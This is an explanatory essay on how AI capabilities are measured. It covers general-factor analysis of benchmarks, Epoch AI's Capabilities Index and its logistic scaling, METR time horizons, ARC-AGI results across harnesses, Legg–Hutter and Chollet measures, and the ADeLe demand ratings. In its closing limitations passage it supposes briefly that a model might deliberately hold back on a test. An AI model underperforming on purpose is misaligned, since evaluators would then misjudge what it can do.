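GPT-4 Turbo did far worse on the Wechsler test's visual tasks than on its verbal ones. Researchers often call such uneven abilities "jagged". Lexin Zhou and colleagues in the ADeLe Team, named after their system for rating what tasks demand, argue that accepting this unevenness is inconsistent with believing that models have only one to three underlying abilities.

Factor analysis finds only abilities that differ between the models in the sample. Nearly all current models can write grammatical English, so grammar will not appear as a factor, however important it is. Neither will an ability that all the models lack. The sample changes with every generation of models, so the factors may change too. In people, the structure of abilities is much more stable, and psychologists spent decades assembling a varied enough set of tests.

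The ADeLe Team attributes the conflicting results of earlier studies to these problems. A 2023 study found three factors in 29 models, Ilić and Gignac found one dominant factor, and Epoch AI, using mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, found one large component and one small one.

A defender of the general factor can accept all of this and still reject the charge of inconsistency. Suppose three models have these scores:

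| Model | Mathematics | Vision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70 | 10 |
| B | 80 | 20 |
| C | 90 | 30 |

If every model scored exactly 60 points higher in mathematics than in vision, the two scores would correlate perfectly and one factor would explain all the differences between the models. The 60-point gap is in the average score for each subject. Factor analysis removes these averages before it begins, so it cannot show whether models as a group are much better at one subject than another.

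Even with a strong general factor, a model can do better on some benchmarks than on others. Suppose the factor accounts for 75% of the variance on every benchmark, and we scale each benchmark's scores to a standard deviation of 15, like IQ. If the remaining 25% is specific to each benchmark, a model's scores on two benchmarks will differ by more than 10 points about a third of the time.

This defence makes the general factor less useful for finding a model's capability boundary. If model C is the best of the three, it will probably beat the others on a new task, but we still don't know whether it can do the task. That also depends on how hard the task is for models in general, which a strong general factor on existing benchmarks doesn't measure. The ADeLe Team is therefore right that a few factors cannot predict how models will do on unfamiliar work, even if its argument from unevenness fails.

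To find out whether the common factor reflects a common ability, Epoch AI suggests giving models a benchmark of something unusual that they have not trained on, and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't tell what would be unusual for them. A developer could run a more direct experiment by training copies of one model on different skills and measuring how much each copy improved at everything else.

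## Putting models on a single capability scale

Models improve so quickly that most benchmarks saturate within months or a few years, so a single benchmark can't measure long-run progress.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, where most of the team works, uses a version of the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say that this is not strictly true and that they made the assumption mainly for simplicity, though the strong correlations between benchmarks make it a reasonable place to start.

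### Capability, difficulty and slope

The ECI uses item response theory, the method that Dhar and colleagues applied to translated questions. Here each model is a test-taker, and each whole benchmark counts as one question. If a model has capability C, and a benchmark has difficulty D and slope α, the model's expected score is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, which turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score rises as capability increases.

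The formula also works backwards, from scores to capabilities. If s is the score, then

C − D = (1/α) ln[s/(1 − s)]

Suppose α = 1 and two models score 88% and 27% on the same benchmark. The first is ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and the second is about 1 unit below it, so the models are 3 units apart.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. Models write machine-learning programs in WeirdML and solve coloured-grid puzzles in ARC-AGI. The table shows the formula's predicted scores for models at different points on the index.

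| Model's capability | WeirdML (α = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 | 87% | 99.3% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

ARC-AGI is better at separating models near its own difficulty, because its curve is steeper there. Models at 169 and 174 on the capability scale get nearly the same score on ARC-AGI, while their WeirdML scores still differ by about four percentage points.

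### Linking old and new models

Two models can be placed on the same scale without taking the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they took. Suppose an old model scores 27% on an easy benchmark and a newer one scores 88%. On a hard benchmark, the newer model scores only 12% and the latest model scores 73%. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, the newer model is 3 units above the old one and the latest is 3 units above the newer one, so the latest is 6 units above the old one. The hard benchmark is also 4 units harder than the easy one, because the newer model is 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 2 units below the hard one's.

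Nobody knows the slopes in advance. If two models score 27% and 88% on one benchmark but 38% and 73% on another, the second benchmark's slope is about half the first's. An estimate from one pair of models could easily be misleading, so Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark.

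The scores alone don't determine the numbers on the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions the same, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore anchors the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Ho and colleagues had instead used WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, as their anchor, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Since the zero is arbitrary, a model at 150 is not one and a half times as capable as a model at 100.

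### The latest values

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169.

An overall score can hide differences between subjects, so Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for some of them. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave Astra 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher on software engineering, at 167.

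Astra's overall score rose from 166 in Lee's analysis to 169 in November. Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds results, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. In November Epoch AI also switched to a Bayesian method, which estimates a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as a reason for the change. The new method can also estimate how likely one model is to be more capable than another. It puts the chance that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%, and the chance that it is more capable than Fable 5.1 at 99%.

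The new method can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI enters them as 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reports that the choice of these values affects the results. It could do so because, with ARC-AGI's slope, the formula gives a capability about 11 points higher for a score of 99.99% than for 99.9%, although a model's other results would dampen the effect.

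### Order and distance

On an interval scale, equal differences in the number represent equal differences in the thing measured. Celsius is an example, because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear and says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150.

Critics object that the ECI can rank models but can't establish the distances between them, because those distances come from the decision to use a logistic curve. They see the same weakness in IQ, where the distances come from the decision to convert ranks into a bell curve.

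Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 50%, 88% and 99% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. The table shows how far apart they are in capability under the logistic curve and two other S-shaped curves that statisticians use. The normal curve gives the area under a bell curve to the left of each point. The complementary log-log curve approaches 100% faster than it leaves 0%.

| Curve | From 50% to 88% | From 88% to 99% | Second step ÷ first step |
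| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic | 1.99 | 2.60 | 1.3 |
| Normal | 1.18 | 1.15 | 1.0 |
| Complementary log-log | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0.7 |

All three curves put the models in the same order, but progress appeared to speed up with the logistic curve, stay steady with the normal curve and slow down with the third.

With many overlapping benchmarks, researchers can check which curve fits best, but only if they assume that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape. If each benchmark b can have its own curve F_b, they can stretch the scale however they like. Let h be any function that always increases. Then

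F_b(C) = F_b(h⁻¹(h(C)))

so a scale that uses h(C) in place of C, with suitably adjusted curves, predicts exactly the same scores. The order of the models survives and the distances do not. The psychologist Joel Michell has long made a related complaint about psychometrics, that researchers assume the traits they study are measurable quantities without testing whether they are.

For a chart covering several years, the choice of curve makes little difference. The models' index values correlate at about 0.97 with their ranks, so a chart of the ranks alone looks much the same. The choice matters more for finer questions, such as whether one release was a bigger advance than the one before.

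A stricter method would use only benchmarks with the same slope. Each extra unit of capability would then multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every benchmark, much as a given lead in chess ratings implies the same odds of winning against any opponent. The ECI's benchmarks have different slopes, so five extra points multiply the odds by about 2.9 on ARC-AGI and 1.5 on WeirdML.

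Even the stricter scale would measure success at answering benchmark questions, which is not the same as ability in the subject. If one pupil gets 60% in a mathematics test and another gets 40%, the first pupil's odds of a correct answer are 2.25 times the second's, but few teachers would conclude that the first is 2.25 times as good at mathematics.

### Tests designed around the models

Progress seems to have sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capabilities rose 1.95 times as fast after April of that year as before. However, when they ran their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

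Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides stronger evidence. For four measures of progress, it tested how well several possible trends predicted later results. The ECI, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale) and an index of mathematics benchmarks all sped up around when reasoning models arrived. Reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as earlier ones. The fourth measure, an index based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

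The critics suggest that new tests may account for some of this. Benchmark writers want to distinguish between the models available at the time, so they choose tasks that are neither trivial nor impossible for those models. Many benchmarks released from 2024 onwards test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are best at.

A change in the mix of tests can look like faster progress. Suppose models gain 10 points a year on reasoning tests and 5 points a year on all others. If half the tests are about reasoning, the average gain is 7.5 points. If that share rises to 80%, the average gain becomes 9 points, which is 20% faster, even though models are improving no faster on either kind of test. Adding reasoning benchmarks can skew the ECI in the same way, although it isn't a simple average.

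Newer benchmarks are also about 1.5 times as steep as those from before 2024, so the same improvement in a model raises its score more. The formula allows for different slopes, but this correction works properly only if all the curves have the same shape.

WeirdML's steady trend fits this explanation, because WeirdML is a single test whose contents did not shift towards reasoning. Epoch AI suggests the trend could also be steady because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on training models for those conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in the trend would be hard to detect.

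Both explanations are consistent with real progress in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI points out that the three measures that showed acceleration are concentrated in those subjects, where computers can easily check answers, and that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much. The measures are therefore good evidence that progress sped up in mathematics and programming, but weaker evidence that it sped up across capabilities in general.

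### The same progress in hours

METR's time horizon makes similar progress look very different. METR fits a logistic curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths:

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a task takes skilled people, and h is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The formula is almost the same as the ECI's, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. METR reports h rather than log h, so a steady rise in log h appears as exponential growth in h.

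When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. The table applies that rule to the ECI scale.

| ECI | Time horizon compared with a model at 130 |
| --- | --- |
| 130 | 1 |
| 140 | 4 times |
| 150 | 16 times |
| 160 | 64 times |
| 170 | 256 times |

On a chart, the left-hand column would form a straight line and the right-hand column would curve steeply upwards. Ho and colleagues found that the two measures still track each other fairly well, with capability accounting for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon.

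Treating hours as an interval scale of capability would be a mistake. METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. If each extra minute represented the same gain in capability, this update would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it was about 1.3 doublings, which seems more plausible.

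Part of the exponential growth in the time horizon may come from how people's completion times rise with difficulty, rather than from the models. The time someone needs tends to multiply as a task gets harder for them. A child who hasn't memorised the multiplication tables might take ten times as long as an adult to work out a simple product, but that doesn't mean the child has a tenth of the adult's ability. The horizon also depends on whose time is measured, since a two-hour task for one programmer may take another four hours. But hours may still be the better unit for someone deciding how much work to hand over, because employers pay for labour by the hour.

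It isn't safe to convert one scale into the other far beyond the original data. By the launch-time rule, Fable 5.2's 24-point lead over GPT-5 would mean a time horizon about 28 times as long. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with OpenAI's and Google's own data on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap shows that the converted figures are a poor guide to work inside a company. Because that work is messier than METR's tasks, the gap doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

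The time horizon is also weaker confirmation of the 2024 acceleration than it appears. METR's easiest tasks are single software actions that take people seconds, and most of the others are longer jobs. If a job has ten steps and a model completes each step 95% of the time, it finishes the job about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes about 90% of the time. The same improvement per step can therefore raise scores on long tasks faster than scores on short ones. Progress on METR's tasks sped up around when the best models moved from the short tasks to the long ones, so both measures may share a distortion.

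### Adding people and four abilities

Placing people on the index is difficult because people and models find different things hard. Most people score nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI's first puzzles but little better than chance on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Many models have done the opposite. A single scale can't place people both above these models, to match the puzzle results, and below them, to match the science results.

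In August 2026 researchers outside Epoch AI rebuilt the index with four abilities instead of one. They also added nine human tiers, ranging from average people to committees of experts. Their formula is

score = c + (1 − c) σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

where c is the score from guessing, each θ is one of the test-taker's abilities, each a is how much the benchmark depends on that ability, and d is the benchmark's difficulty. Because the formula adds the abilities together, a strong one can make up for a weak one. The researchers also tried a version in which a test-taker needs every ability at once, but it never settled on an answer.

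They named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most:

- **Fluid intelligence**, from abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. The best models had probably passed average people but not experts.
- **Scientific knowledge and reasoning**, from tests such as GPQA and FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems. Models had probably passed every human tier.
- **Agentic capabilities**, from long practical tasks. The best models were just reaching the level of a skilled generalist.
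- **Legacy question answering**, from older benchmarks that are mostly saturated. People appeared to be ahead.

The researchers do not believe the last result, because nobody had run the benchmarks that best define this ability on a model newer than mid-2024. The comparison was therefore between people and old models, and they left it out of their forecasts. They also doubt that the second ability has much to do with doing science, because its benchmarks reward broad recall. Skilled generalists scored 22% on the hardest version of GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing.

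The four-ability version predicted held-back scores much better than a single scale did, but only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs found different sets of abilities, so the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new release in a family of models is probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently, and in those runs the best models were still below average people in fluid intelligence. These placements also became outdated quickly, since GPT-6.2 now scores close to the maximum even on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

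Using four abilities helps with the uneven strengths of people and models, but each ability still gets its distances from the assumed logistic curve.

### Where one number is still useful

Epoch AI keeps a single scale because it lets people compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, and follow progress after individual benchmarks saturate. The scale is also very cheap to produce, because it uses existing results and doesn't need thousands of users to vote on models' answers. Epoch AI hopes it could give early warning if AI begins to speed up its own development.

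The critique affects rankings least, because a ranking needs only the order of the models. Rankings still depend on which benchmarks go into the index, and a specialised model can rank below models that it outperforms in its own field. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same.

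Predicting scores on similar benchmarks also works fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted formula explained 81% of the variation between models on average, though it was tested largely on the data used to fit it. Such predictions don't require the scale's units to have any deeper meaning.

Claims about the size or speed of progress need more care than claims about which model is ahead. For example, Gringras and Salahshoor's finding that most published studies tested outdated models depends only on the index ranking models correctly, but their estimate of how fast the gap is growing also depends on the distances between scores being right. An apparent acceleration in the index is a good reason to investigate, preferably with tests whose content has not changed.

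The index also can't show whether the best model is good enough for a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

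## Tests built for machines

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop giving machines human tests and to design tests for AI from the start. Some researchers have tried this by defining intelligence mathematically, without referring to people, and others by measuring how efficiently a system learns something new. ADeLe, a method published in 2026, rates how much of each ability a task requires to find the level at which a model starts to fail.

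### Reward in every possible environment

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition of intelligence that applies to any agent, whether a person, an animal or a program. They had boiled down some 70 existing definitions to the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. Their measure adds up the agent's results in every environment μ that a computer could simulate:

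Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count the most.

A sum like this doesn't show where an agent's capability ends. Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 10 and 20 bits. Agent A earns 0.9 in the simple one and nothing in the complex one, while agent B earns 0.8 and the maximum of 1. A scores 0.00088 and B 0.00078, so the measure ranks A higher, although only B can cope with the complex environment.

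Nobody can calculate the measure either, because no program can compute K for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to search through all strings of symbols and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. But because that short program prints the string, the string's complexity would be far below a million bits, which is a contradiction.

Researchers can still find upper limits on K, because any program that generates an environment is at least as long as the shortest one. But they usually can't prove that no shorter program exists. Evaluators face the same asymmetry when they look for a model's limits.

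K also depends on the programming language. Switching languages can change K by only a limited number of bits, but a difference of 10 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

Hernández-Orallo, who helped design the C-test, tried to turn these ideas into practical tests. He called the project universal psychometrics because it aimed to put people, animals and machines on one scale. In 2010 he and Dowe proposed a test that replaced K with a measure that also counts the time a program takes to run. That measure can be calculated because a search can abandon any program that has already run too long to beat the best one found. The test used a sample of environments instead of all of them. It moved to harder environments when the agent did well and to easier ones when it did badly, so the difficulty would settle near the agent's limit.

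People and a basic learning program called Q-learning got similar scores on a simplified version tried in 2011. People can do much more than Q-learning, so the test didn't measure most of what makes them capable. Randomly generated environments also rarely resemble tasks people want done, so even a precise limit on such a test would be little help in predicting whether a model could find a software fault.

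### Learning from a few examples

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a measure of intelligence always needs a range of tasks, and that no single scale fits all possible minds. For now, he argued, researchers can meaningfully assess only the range of tasks relevant to people. He also objected to measuring skill alone, because a developer can reach a high level of skill at any task with enough data or built-in knowledge. For example, a chess program may beat every human player but be unable to learn another game.

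Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving aside how much weight each task gets, a task's contribution to the score is roughly

skill × GD / (P + E)

GD is how far the task goes beyond what the system practised. P is how much of the solution the system had at the start, and E is how much relevant new information it received while learning. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with GD = 0.4 and E = 0.3. If the first started with P = 0.1, its ratio is 0.4/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1. If the second started with P = 0.5, its ratio is 0.4/(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.5, which is half as high because it started with more of the solution.

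This formula has the same practical problem as Legg and Hutter's, because Chollet defined GD, P and E by the lengths of shortest programs. In his test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), he tried to control these quantities instead of calculating them. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) counts 900 handmade tasks in the original collection. Test-takers see a few examples of a coloured grid turning into another grid, work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks are meant to require only what people know from a very early age about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. They contain no words or learned symbols such as arrows.

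In task a85d4709, for example, each grid has three rows of three cells, and one cell in each row is grey. The position of the grey cell determines the colour of the whole row in the answer. The test-taker has to notice this and work out which colour goes with which position.

ARC controls for prior knowledge less well in models than in people. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) cites reports that the training data for OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 included the public ARC tasks. By Chollet's definition, a model that has practised on hundreds of similar puzzles should get less credit for a correct answer, but the ordinary ARC score gives it full credit.

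### People and models on ARC-AGI-3

Models have nearly saturated the first two versions of the test, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The third, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a way to win.

The organisers tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions, counting only players who completed it. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The organisers had expected people to continue using fewer actions than AI models.

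ARC Prize lists a score of 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 99.95% for GPT-6 less than eight weeks later. In November, GPT-6.2 scored 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. Part of the jump between July and September may come from a change of harness, the software around the model. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

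| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

An evaluator who used only the Standard harness would have concluded that many of these games were beyond Astra's ability. At high effort, the run with the better harness also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $41,000.

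ARC-AGI-3 roughly located a limit of the models of July 2026, which could solve few of the games. It can't do this for GPT-6.2, which has no failures left to analyse. ARC Prize doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra has reached human-level general intelligence, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

A model can also solve one of the older ARC puzzles without being able to use its rule in other ways. Beger and colleagues tested this by asking models to write a program that carries out the rule, judge which of five examples follow it, invent a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an answer to a possible starting grid. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 88% of the 400 puzzles in the usual way but passed all five extra tests on only 38%. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, solved just 63% in the usual way and passed all five on 39%.

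Some of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass every test. A model that passed each extra test 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time. The results also depended on which examples the model got. On 15 of 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had previously passed everything, it failed at least one of ten fresh sets of questions. On 50 newly written puzzles, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time. Beger and colleagues didn't give the five tests to ordinary people, so it is unclear how many would pass. The models were also older than those that saturated ARC-AGI-3, and most ran at low reasoning effort.

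### Rating the demands of a task

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", starts by rating the tasks. For *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) collected 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and rated each on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, understanding text, and knowing what one doesn't know. Five cover areas of knowledge, such as natural science. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it, which can also affect its difficulty.

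Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or above. A written guide describes each level and gives three examples of it. One sample question contains four statements about five groups, such as "no C are D", and asks what follows about two groups that no statement mentions together. Zhou and colleagues suggest this question might be level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other minds.

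They wanted level 4 to be about equally difficult on every scale, so they tied the levels to how many people could answer a question. The table gives their rule of thumb and the school levels they used for the knowledge scales.

| Level | Knowledge required | People who could answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Elementary school | Nearly everyone |
| 2 | Middle school | 1 in 10 |
| 3 | High school | 1 in 100 |
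| 4 | Undergraduate | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | Graduate | 1 in 10,000 |

ADeLe therefore relies more on human comparisons than Legg and Hutter's measure does. Zhou and colleagues haven't checked these proportions by testing people, and they leave a proper calibration to future work.

GPT-4o did the rating because there were 289,944 ratings to make, 18 for each of 16,108 questions. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 questions on each scale themselves and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. They measured agreement on an index where 1 is perfect and anything above 0.7 usually counts as good. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 and was at least 0.75 on every scale.

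The ratings also show what existing benchmarks measure. MedCalcBench is meant to test medical calculation, but its questions vary mainly in how carefully the test-taker must scan the text for information. The questions in TimeQA, which is meant to test reasoning about time, vary mainly in how much everyday knowledge they require. None of the 20 benchmarks covered a good range of the abilities it was meant to measure while keeping other demands low. This helps explain why researchers reach opposite conclusions about whether models can "reason".

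### Finding where a model starts to fail

Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on the questions. To estimate a model's ability on one scale, they look at its success rate at each level of demand. At level 3 of natural science, for example, they count only questions that demand no more than level 3 of anything else. Otherwise, a model might fail a chemistry question because of the algebra in it. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates:

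P(success) = σ(a(θ − d))

Here d is the level of demand, θ is the model's ability and a is the steepness of the curve. When d equals θ, the model succeeds half the time. The formula resembles the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but in ADeLe the difficulty comes from the written guide, not from other models' scores, so a new model's results don't change the estimates for older ones.

Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for natural science ability and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions to the test would lower that percentage to below 40%, but the estimated ability would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not change.

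An ability of 4.3 doesn't mean that a model can reliably do everything below level 4.3. For a 95% success rate, the demand has to be lower than the ability by

ln(0.95/0.05)/a ≈ 2.94/a

The model reaches 95% at about level 2.8 if the curve has a steepness of 2, but only at about level 1.4 if the steepness is 1. A hospital that needs dependable answers would therefore have to look at the whole curve. In the study, the curves were steep for scanning text and much flatter for knowledge of social science, so a single number describes a model's limit better on the first scale.

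The spacing of the levels is also a choice. Zhou and colleagues want level 6 to mean twice the demand of level 3, but by their rule of thumb, for every thousand people who can answer a level 3 question, only one can answer a level 6 question. Level 6 is twice as demanding only if difficulty is counted in powers of ten.

### Predicting results on unseen tasks

The ratings can also predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly before anyone runs the model on it. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The forest estimated the model's probability of success from a question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess.

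They tested these predictions on questions left out of the training. The AUROC score in the table is the chance that a question the model got right had a higher predicted probability of success than one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect predictions would score 1. The last column shows the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual success rates.

| Questions to predict | AUROC | Average error in probability |
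| --- | --- | --- |
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point |
| Questions from unseen tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Questions from unseen benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

Predicting from a model's average score gets 0.5, because the average is the same for every question. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions did about as well as ADeLe on familiar tasks but scored 0.79 on unseen ones. ADeLe's advantage on unseen tasks was small, but it was larger on unseen benchmarks, and its predictions come with reasons that people can read. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same ratings to estimate risk before a model generates an answer.

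These results support the demand ratings more directly than the ability estimates, because the random forest doesn't use θ. The ratings could predict well even if the fitted levels described a model's limits poorly.

### One model's profile

DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, had an ability of 4.5 for reasoning about quantities, 4.3 for logical reasoning and 4.2 for finding general patterns in examples. The table compares its results on four benchmarks that are supposed to test reasoning.

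| Benchmark | What a typical question demands | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | Levels 2, 1 and 0 on the three scales | 90.5% |
| OlymMATH Easy | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Hard, but otherwise similar | 61.8% |
| GPQA | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but more scientific knowledge | 59.1% |
| OlymMATH Hard | About level 4, and sometimes 5 | 13.3% |

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, every demand is at least two levels below the model's ability, so the model should do well. Zhou and colleagues expect that reducing its quantitative ability to 3 would have little effect on its performance, but reducing it to 1 would have a large effect. The other scales matter too. The model did slightly worse on GPQA than on OlymMATH Easy, even though GPQA required easier reasoning, probably because the model didn't know enough science.

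The profile correctly identifies OlymMATH Hard as the hardest of the four benchmarks, but it doesn't predict how badly the model did. The benchmark's typical demands are close to the model's abilities, so a simple comparison suggests that the model should answer about half the questions correctly, but it answered only 13.3%. Several high demands in one question may be harder to meet together than separately, or the difficulty may come from something the scales don't measure.

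The preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives an example of how an evaluator would ideally use a profile of a system's abilities. A system has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail because its second ability is two levels too low, however strong its third one is. An overall score, like the one from the Epoch Capabilities Index, could not identify which ability was too low.

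ADeLe comes closer than the other approaches to mapping a model's limits, because it estimates where the model starts to fail on each scale and rates new tasks on the same scales. An evaluator can then estimate how well the model would do on a task it hasn't been tested on, which neither Legg and Hutter's sum nor an ARC score makes possible.

### Where the map can be wrong

The map depends on who rates the demands. The five people who checked GPT-4o's ratings had all co-written the study, and they sometimes lacked the knowledge to rate the hardest questions. Ratings by DeepSeek-V3, another large model, agreed with theirs almost as well as GPT-4o's did and gave similarly good predictions, so the results don't depend on a quirk of GPT-4o. But two language models may make the same errors about what makes a question hard, as the models in the Brazilian exam study did.

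A rater may also describe a different method from the one the model uses to reach the answer. If a question looks like a long calculation but has a shortcut, a model that uses the shortcut will seem better at calculating than it is. The scale for unusual questions is meant to detect memorised answers, but GPT-4o's ratings can only be guesses about what was in other models' training data.

The 18 scales cover only text, so they don't measure vision, robotics or the use of software tools. Zhou and colleagues also discarded tasks with long answers or several valid ones, and questions on which two AI graders disagreed. Models may have different limits on work that is hard to grade, which this collection can't measure. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since it developed the first version, and it is asking other researchers to help extend the scales.

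The collection also has very few good questions at level 5 or above. The best of the 15 models still had a fair chance of success at that level, so the data don't show where they would fail. To make the curves fall, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point at level 20, where they assume every model scores zero, and give it half the total weight in the fit. Any ability above 5 therefore depends partly on that assumption. The assumption would matter even more for today's models, which are much stronger than OpenAI's o1, the best model in the study.

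Finally, a profile holds only for the conditions of the test. Most models could write up to 2,000 tokens per answer, reasoning models could write about 16,000, and o1 ran at its low reasoning setting. A different token budget could change the estimated abilities, as a different harness changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. An ADeLe profile also doesn't show whether a model failed because it lacked an ability or because it held back. An evaluator would need to fit a new profile for each set-up that matters, or treat the existing one as a lower bound on what the model might achieve with better elicitation.

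### Generality instead of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop the word "intelligence" from evaluation altogether. (Dhar and Søgaard also worked on the study of translated benchmarks.) They argue that people who test models for intelligence usually make three assumptions:

- **Generality:** a good system should do many different tasks.
- **Stability:** some fixed set of tasks can represent everything that matters.
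- **Realism:** a real property called intelligence explains why a system does well.

They think evaluators need only the first. Fixed sets of tasks go out of date, and psychologists still disagree about what intelligence is. Correlated scores don't prove that a single property causes them, as Thomson showed with his theory of bonds. Dhar and colleagues add that people don't always prefer to use the models with higher ARC scores.

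In their simplest definition, a model's generality is its average performance over a range of tasks Q:

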